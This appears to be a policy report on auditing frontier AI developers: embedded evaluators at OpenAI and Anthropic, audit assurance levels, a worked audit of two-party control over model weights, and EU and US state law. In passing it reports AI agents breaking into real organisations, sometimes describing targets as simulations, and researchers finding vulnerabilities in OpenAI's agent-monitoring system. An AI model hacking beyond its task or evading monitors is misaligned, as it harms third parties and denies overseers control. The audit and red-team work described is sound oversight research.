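Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to a METR post reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR considered this more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. A company could still withhold evidence and leave readers with a conclusion they cannot test.

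### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

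As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports, only to have confidential information redacted. One proposal was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would protect trade secrets but might make staff less willing to speak openly.

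On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access to systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

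Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against embedding firms with such commercial ties.

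### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the company's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

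ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) describes Apollo's terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
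|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Material on agreed models, periods and questions |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before others discuss anything substantive |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
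| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. But none of the four assessors can read its internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In late May one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board and the leaders did not. An assessor might discover such a gap by searching staff messages, but if limited to interviews with approved employees, would need one of them to happen to know about the board. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

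Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring corroboration is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken, but OpenAI may be the only possible source of it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment, planned for 2027, would come closest, because it would examine how test results inform release decisions.

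Employees may also hesitate to talk. Before OpenAI completed these agreements, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a written rule on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the company and its employees.

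Some of the most useful outside checking at OpenAI took place before the November agreements. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. They tested a control directly, which the July inquiry had not done. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced it in November.

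## How an auditor would test the controls

The outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 mostly study how models behave. An auditor of internal controls would ask narrower questions, such as whether a second person gave approval each time someone opened the model weights last year. Three recent proposals describe who could do this work, what they would see and how far anyone could rely on their conclusions.

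### Three proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a short test of one system to continuous inspection of a whole company. It gives rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–600,000 |
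| 2 | Months or longer | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own test results, and staff followed the release rules for this model | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Every model, and any system, process or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
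| 4 | Continuous | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit could not establish that two-party control over weights works, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could discover that staff skip the approval step, but still assumes that the samples are representative and nobody is hiding anything. An auditor would expect to catch most deliberate concealment only at level 3 or above.

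Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Developers and philanthropists now pay for most outside assessment, but at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

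They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, a developer might secure its customer service well but leave its stored weights exposed. An auditor testing two-party control would make this error by checking only one storage system when three others also hold copies of the weights.

The second proposal is less ambitious. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls for outsiders to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, meaning its published policy for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. The developer pays for the review and decides how much the reviewer sees. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents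 whenever the company chooses. In the most thorough version, the firm brings in technical specialists every 12 months, who also interview staff, watch them work and read system logs.

The reviewer first has to turn each promise into something testable. "We protect our weights" is too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the reviewer could check whether a second person approved each request, whether access closed on time, and whether somebody examined each use of emergency access the next day. If these checks pass, the review supports the conclusion that the company did what it promised. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether the promise is good enough to separate "adequacy reviews".

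A bad result may change little, because in the most limited version of the review the company discloses only that a review took place and delays nothing. In fuller versions, it commits beforehand to hold back certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed failures in key areas. If the review happens on a set date each year, staff can also improve their behaviour just before the reviewer visits, so an auditor should test records from the whole year.

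Internal audit, the third proposal, gives the auditor the best access. The company pays the auditors from its own budget, but their head reports to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe a normal cycle in which auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and the rest every one to three years. Auditors can also have software test some controls continuously, and after an incident they can carry out a rapid review in six to eight weeks. If they see enough evidence, they can give the board "reasonable assurance" that a control works. If the company withholds logs or other technical evidence, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not examine.

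Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors depend too much on the company to reassure outsiders on their own. That seems right, but a board also needs to hear about a broken control within weeks, and an annual outside review may come too late. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix, with an internal head of audit bringing in outside specialists. Employees can then keep the most sensitive files while outsiders repeat some of the tests.

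### One audit of two-party control

Suppose an AI developer has engineers in San Francisco and London, and a few who work from home elsewhere. It stores its model weights with two cloud providers. A second authorised person must approve each request to access the weights, and access expires after four hours. An auditor wants to know whether staff followed this rule throughout 2026.

The auditor begins by asking for every request made that year, including any that colleagues refused, that expired or that used the emergency route. Both offices have to use the same time zone. At 5 p.m. on 31 December in San Francisco it is already 2027 in London, so a request made then could drop out of both years' lists. The auditor also keeps the exact search that produced the list so someone else can repeat it. The list contains 2,400 requests.

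Testing the 2,400 requests on the list can't reveal a request that was left off it. The request numbers run from 10,001 to 12,412, so there should be 2,412 requests, and 12 are missing. Engineers may have abandoned 12 unfinished forms, or someone may have deleted 12 records. During the year, the auditor also had staff at each location file harmless requests at known times, and now checks that all of them are on the list.

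The strongest check of completeness is still to match every opening of the weights in the storage systems' own records to a valid approval. This requires a full list of the places where the weights are stored, which the engineers may not have. The cloud providers' bills can help find forgotten copies, because providers charge for storing files of several terabytes whether or not anyone uses them. The auditor also needs records for the whole year. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had destroyed data before investigators needed it. An auditor should therefore ask the company in January to keep that year's logs.

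For each request, the auditor checks that the requester and the approver were different people, that the approval came before the access, and that the access closed on time. The auditor also checks that the approver had authority on the day of the approval. An auditor who relied on today's staff list would wrongly clear someone who had been approving requests since June but only gained the right to do so in November. The auditor also compares accounts with the staff database, because one person may hold two accounts.

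The comparison with the storage records shows 14 openings without a valid approval. A program that copies weights to new servers made nine of them, under a written exception. Three were emergencies that somebody reviewed the next day. One was a false alarm caused by two clocks that differ by 90 seconds. In the last case, an engineer in London opened the file at 17:20, although access should have ended at 15:00.

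The auditor traces this to a program that closes expired access, which had stopped working in the London region for six hours. The auditor then looks up every session that should have closed during those hours, because the fault left all of them open. The auditor also checks whether the failure set off an alert. If nobody knew until the auditor asked, the company's monitoring is a second weakness. The nine openings by the copying program need checking too, because a written exception proves only that somebody allowed them, and an intruder could have used the program's account.

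Finally, the auditor repeats one request live, choosing the engineer and the hour without notice. The test uses a dummy file under the same permission rules as the weights. The engineer tries to open the file without asking, then files a request and tries to approve it themselves. Both attempts should fail. A colleague in the other office then approves the request, and the engineer opens the file. Four hours later, the engineer tries to open it again and should fail. Every attempt should appear in the log. The auditor runs the test in both clouds because each has its own permission settings and an engineer may have changed only one of them.

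### Screens, files and direct access

A remote auditor may get evidence through a shared screen, an exported file, or a read-only account on the system. The same log entries can deserve different amounts of trust depending on how the auditor gets them.

When an employee shares a screen with the auditor, the employee chooses what to open and search for. A filter set to "approved" hides every emergency request, and a test system can look like the real one. The auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by dictating the search and asking the employee to clear all filters and show the system's address. The shared screen is then good evidence of a current setting, such as whether the system lets people approve their own requests, but poor evidence of what happened over a year, because nobody can check 2,400 rows as they scroll past.

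An exported file lets the auditor sort, count and compare the rows. But an employee could have changed or removed some before sending it, deliberately or by mistake. If the file has exactly 10,000 rows, the auditor should suspect that the export tool stopped at its limit. If the logging system uses a hash chain and keeps copies of its latest hash elsewhere, the auditor can check a complete export against those copies, which makes the file almost as good as direct access to the logs.

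A read-only account lets the auditor run and repeat any search, and follow leads without telling the company which entries look suspicious. The auditor should insist on this access for the approval log and the storage records, because the main test fails if either is incomplete. The account may still cover only one region, so the auditor should compare its totals with those from an administrator's account. Since a live system can change overnight, the auditor needs to save a copy of whatever supports a finding.

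### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the auditor tests 60 requests, chosen at random from the 2,400, and finds no fault. If the true share of faulty requests is p, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)^60. The auditor can find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample by setting that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

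At 95 per cent confidence, the fault rate could therefore be as high as about 4.9 per cent. A company with that fault rate would still pass the test about one time in 20. The company in this example could have made around 115 faulty approvals in the year.

| Requests tested, all clean | Highest fault rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

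An auditor learns even less about small groups from a random sample. Suppose engineers working from home made 200 of the 2,400 requests. A sample of 60 would include about five of theirs, and even if all five were clean, the fault rate among the 200 could be as high as 45 per cent. If the auditor suspects that approvals are weaker for remote staff at night, it makes sense to test all 200.

Rare faults are the hardest to find this way. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, Claude had reached real organisations in only six. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six:

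1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.042

An auditor would have had to examine about 55,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one break-in. This assumes the auditor would recognise a break-in when reading about it, even though the model may describe its target as a simulation.

### When software has to check every record

Sampling works well for faults that are fairly common or that a company can fix. It is the wrong method when a single fault can cause serious harm, such as when somebody copies the weights or a hacking test reaches the internet. In those cases the auditor needs to check every record, and if there are too many for people to read, software has to do it.

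Approvals are easy to test in full. A computer can match 2,400 requests with the storage records in seconds, so there is little reason to test only 60. People can then concentrate on the exceptions and use a sample to judge questions that software handles less reliably, such as whether an approver had considered the stated reason.

Offline tests are also easy to check, because software only has to look for outside connections. Searching transcripts for misconduct is harder. The auditor can measure how well a search works by adding transcripts of known misconduct and counting how many it finds. But even if it finds all 50 added transcripts, it could still have a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, and invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

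Reading a sample of the transcripts that the search cleared adds a little assurance. If a sample of 300 is clean, as many as 1 per cent of the rest, about 1,400 out of 141,006, could still be bad. A search also can't find anything in records it doesn't cover, which is how Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. The auditor therefore has to prove that the list of records is complete, even when software checks every entry.

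### Access that does not create a leak

An auditor with more access can leak more. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but that count isn't limited to auditors, so it doesn't show how often audits lead to leaks. The risk is still real, because someone who learns exactly how a developer guards its weights knows much of what a thief would want to know.

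Part of the solution is to show auditors only what they need. To audit approvals, they need the logs but not the weights. Where auditors do need sensitive technical material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room. The remote version is a desktop that runs on the company's servers, where auditors can read files but can't copy text out, attach a drive or take a screenshot. The company logs what they open. The paper sensibly reserves the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, for a secure room at the developer's headquarters, since an auditor at home could still photograph the screen.

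A developer can also limit how much an auditor sees. When Apollo Research tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, for scheming, OpenAI let it read the models' hidden reasoning for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. These limits allowed Apollo to look for signs of deception but kept it from collecting the reasoning in bulk.

The auditor also has information to protect, because a developer that can watch the tests can learn what the auditor looks for and prepare for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect both sides. Protecting the auditor's methods conflicts with the close monitoring that clean rooms rely on. As a compromise, the developer's security team could hold the session records and keep them from the staff under audit.

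OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out a way of testing a model that keeps both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions secret. The trial used OpenMined's PySyft software and secure enclaves, the protected areas that confidential computing creates, on Nvidia H100 chips. In this kind of evaluation, the developer and the evaluator check the enclave by remote attestation, then send it the model and the questions in encrypted form. A program in the enclave runs the test and releases only the result that they agreed to share.

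According to Brundage and colleagues, the trial covered only small systems that were not in production. The trial is good evidence that the parts can work together, but weak evidence that they would work for a frontier model, which has to run at useful speed across many chips that all need protection. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the model in the enclave was the one that customers or staff use. In principle, the same method could be used to audit approvals, with a program in an enclave matching the approval log with the storage records and showing the auditor only the openings without a valid approval.

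### What companies have promised

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues named two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, that had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Seven frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. The scores reflect what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do, so a developer with a capable audit team could still score zero on that criterion if its framework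 doesn't mention the team.

Vague wording makes even a published promise hard to audit. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it could comply without ever consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation. A reviewer could then check the records to see whether the consultation took place.

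A precise promise can also direct attention to the procedure instead of its effect. Suppose a company promises to review access rights every quarter, and holds all four meetings but never removes anyone's access. It would pass a compliance review, but an auditor who tested the effect by trying the accounts of people who had left would find that some still worked. Gomez and colleagues recount a real example, in which the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers used them.

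The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, distinguishes between reviewing the design of an AI model test and running the test again. A design review may reveal that a test meant to measure the ability to make a biological weapon measures general knowledge of microbiology instead. It can't catch faults that appear only when somebody runs the test, such as the open connection at Irregular.

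Frontier Model Forum members think both methods are useful, but repeating tests costs more and may require sharing trade secrets. It makes sense to repeat tests that determine whether a company must add safeguards, or that outsiders' safety depends on.

### Cost, payment and the shortage of auditors

An audit takes staff time as well as the auditor's fee. Homewood and colleagues point out that senior managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers have to check what the reviewer receives, and engineers have to give interviews. Much of this takes as long at a small company as at a large one. They suggest that the company review itself first and appoint one person to handle the reviewer's requests. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, because $1 million would pay for only a few senior engineers. It is a stronger objection for small developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept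 that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic audit.

Payment by the audited company is a more serious problem. An auditor who reports a failure may lose the client, even if the contract forbids linking the fee to the result. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors tended to approve accounts without proper scrutiny. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its income. An audit firm whose income came only from four frontier developers, in equal shares, would get 25 per cent from each.

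Homewood and colleagues counter that auditors have a reputation to protect. That argument works best when outsiders can read the reports and later compare them with events. If a company publishes only that a review took place, nobody can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

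Qualified people are also scarce. The same paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many experts own shares in the developers. The paper would bar them from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold directly, but would let them assist if they disclose the holding. Its estimate of the shortage is plausible, though several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more work if audits spread.

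Homewood and colleagues propose pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to test controls and handle secrets, with an evaluation group that understands frontier AI. The shortage of AI specialists should affect some audits much less than others. Reading an AI agent's transcript for signs of deception takes rare skill, but an experienced IT auditor can compare approvals with storage records. Developers could therefore start auditing two-party control now, without waiting for more specialists.

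## What the law lets regulators and auditors inspect

Nearly all outside checks on AI developers so far have needed the developer's consent. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand records from developers of the most capable AI models and fine those that refuse. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits. Other American rules rely mostly on developers' reports about themselves.

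### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose AI models they are built on. The scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, so a weak control on model weights can breach the law.

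The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and can use four powers:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
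4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission's power to order repairs is narrower, because the text adopted in 2024 lets it require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. If documents alone showed that people could still reach model weights after their access should have expired, the Commission could seek a fine, but it would apparently need an evaluation before it could order a repair.

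*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, demand access to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. With an engineer's permissions, an inspector could repeat an auditor's live test of two-party control. No court has settled whether Article 92 of the AI Act, which covers evaluations of models, allows such a test. A developer might object that it examines staff procedures rather than a model. The Commission could reply that evaluations may be used to check whether the provider complies with the Act, including the security duty.

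The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the provider from learning what inspectors look for, but it also leaves a gap in the log that protects the weights, so an intruder active at the same time might escape notice. Although the regulation doesn't require it, the Commission could keep its own sealed record of each session and give the provider the start and end times, so that a later auditor can account for the gap.

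Outside experts may carry out evaluations. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject an expert who has such contracts. Mandatory rejection could exclude METR, Apollo Research and most other experienced evaluators, because they have worked with the developers they would examine.

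Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In an urgent case, it can act sooner and keep a model off the market based on a prima facie finding that the provider broke the rules.

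Inspectors have a weaker claim to enter offices or question staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* attributes that power, and the power to inspect premises, to Article 75a, which covers certain AI systems but not the models themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office could perhaps question OpenAI's engineers about ChatGPT. It is unclear whether it could also ask them who approved access to the weights.

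### What the Code of Practice asks for

"Adequate" security is too vague to audit, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a provider may show that it complies by other means. The middle column below summarises the chapter, and the last column lists records inferred from it.

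| Subject | What signatories undertake | What an inspector could request |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Keep track of every device and place that stores them | The register of copies, to compare with the cloud provider's bills |
| Access to the weights | Authorise only the people and programs that need it, and audit this at least every six months | The access list and the last two audits |
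| Human insiders | Check the background of staff and contractors who could reach the weights | The date of each person's check and of their first access |
| AI models as insiders | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, for example with sandboxes | Results of attempts to escape |
| Security assurance | Test the defences, including by simulated attacks on networks and buildings | Findings, and the date of each repair |

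These measures protect "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public can't download. Claude's weights count as unreleased even though millions of people use Claude. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, so a signatory that doesn't run background checks is not automatically in breach.

Signatories must also name the attackers they intend to stop, and must include insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, the people who can get access to systems that process weights. The Code seems to require more, because it asks for background checks on the people Anthropic's standard leaves out. Anthropic could still argue that covering the remaining insiders is enough, since each signatory sets its own security goal and the Commission has not published a view on how much of the insider threat that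 goal must cover.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Commission officials were already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic in July. Both companies had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

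The first formal requests followed on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

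Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions concerned how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. They covered digital and physical protection, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She would not name the recipients but confirmed they included developers of the most advanced models. She had not written to every provider because the Commission was already talking closely with some.

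Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for a separate set of requests on copyright and training data, so the number of companies that had to answer questions about security may be much smaller.

The duty to answer the requests looks clear, but it is uncertain whether a provider could be fined for ignoring the first one. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a simple request carries no duty to reply, although a misleading reply can bring a fine. For models, Article 91 obliges the provider to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to. Euractiv describes a gentler sequence, in which the Commission sends a second request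 if the first goes unanswered and only then considers a fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. She adds that her outlet had not independently verified the report. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the first requests asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts the same day to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

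Neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published the answers, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation or a fine by early December 2026. It may be short of staff as much as evidence. Earlier in the year only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and AP reported in July that 38 more were joining the office.

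### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. Developers used to make such promises voluntarily, but breaking the framework is now illegal, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nobody routinely inspects the controls, but the state's emergency services office receives a summary of the developer's internal-use assessments, by default every three months, and reports of "critical safety incidents".

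The definition of such incidents covers unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a copy of a model, the developer would have no duty to report it under that heading until the theft led to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

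Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar except for the audits that Illinois requires. Each large developer must undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must review both compliance with the act and the internal controls meant to ensure it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. In auditing terms, the law covers the operating effectiveness of controls as well as their design.

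The public may get few details about a developer's safety controls. Illinois exempts some of the information from freedom-of-information requests, and only the attorney general can sue, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises. Developers that redact what they publish must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An investigator could therefore still find it after an accident.

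The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation, with a higher limit of $3 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to sample logs costs $1 million or more. Refusing a first audit could therefore cost a developer no more than having one, unless the state counted several violations. Most developers would probably comply anyway, because a public lawsuit over refusing would alarm customers.

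California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill would require a developer to let an auditor inspect its controls.

Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that refuses to let its auditor in breaks its commitment but not the law. An earlier federal scheme for vetting models before release is even harder to assess, because the White House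 had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

| | Who checks | What they may see | Internal use | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State agency reads the developer's reports | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Covered | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State office reads the developer's reports | Much the same | Covered | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
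| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Evidence of compliance and internal controls | Covered | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Private body approved by the state | What certification requires | Unclear | No certificate |
| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | State oversees the auditors | No new access to developers | Unclear | No duty to be audited |
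| White House Accord | Outside auditor and board committee | No legal right of access | Unclear | No legal penalty |

### Weights in two countries, staff in a third

Suppose a Californian developer keeps copies of its model's weights in Virginia and Ireland, on one American cloud provider's servers. The model's engineers are in London, and the provider stores the logs in Ireland. In March somebody opened the weights from a laptop in London without approval. The developer sells the model in the EU and Illinois.

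The EU and Illinois can both claim jurisdiction over a developer even if its servers are elsewhere. The EU's rules apply to models sold there, wherever the company is based. Illinois's SB 315 covers developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

| Record | Who holds it | European Commission | Illinois auditor | What is unclear |
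|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals for access to weights | Developer | Requests it from the developer | Gets it from the developer | Whether the EU security duty covers the Virginia copy |
| Log of who opened the weights | Cloud provider, in the developer's account | Requests it from the developer | Gets it from the developer | How long the developer had to keep it |
| Log of the provider's technicians | Cloud provider | Gets only what the developer can obtain | Gets only what the developer can obtain | Whether the developer is liable if the provider refuses |
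| Laptop and staff records | Developer's London office | Requests them from the developer | Gets them from the developer | How far British privacy law limits the transfer |
| Engineers' own accounts | Engineers in London | Has no clear power to interview them about a model | Interviews them if the developer arranges it | Whether the developer must make them available |

California and New York would not routinely see any of these records. Their attorneys general could seek them in an investigation, and a state without a frontier AI law can do the same under its general powers. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena weeks later, The Next Web reports.

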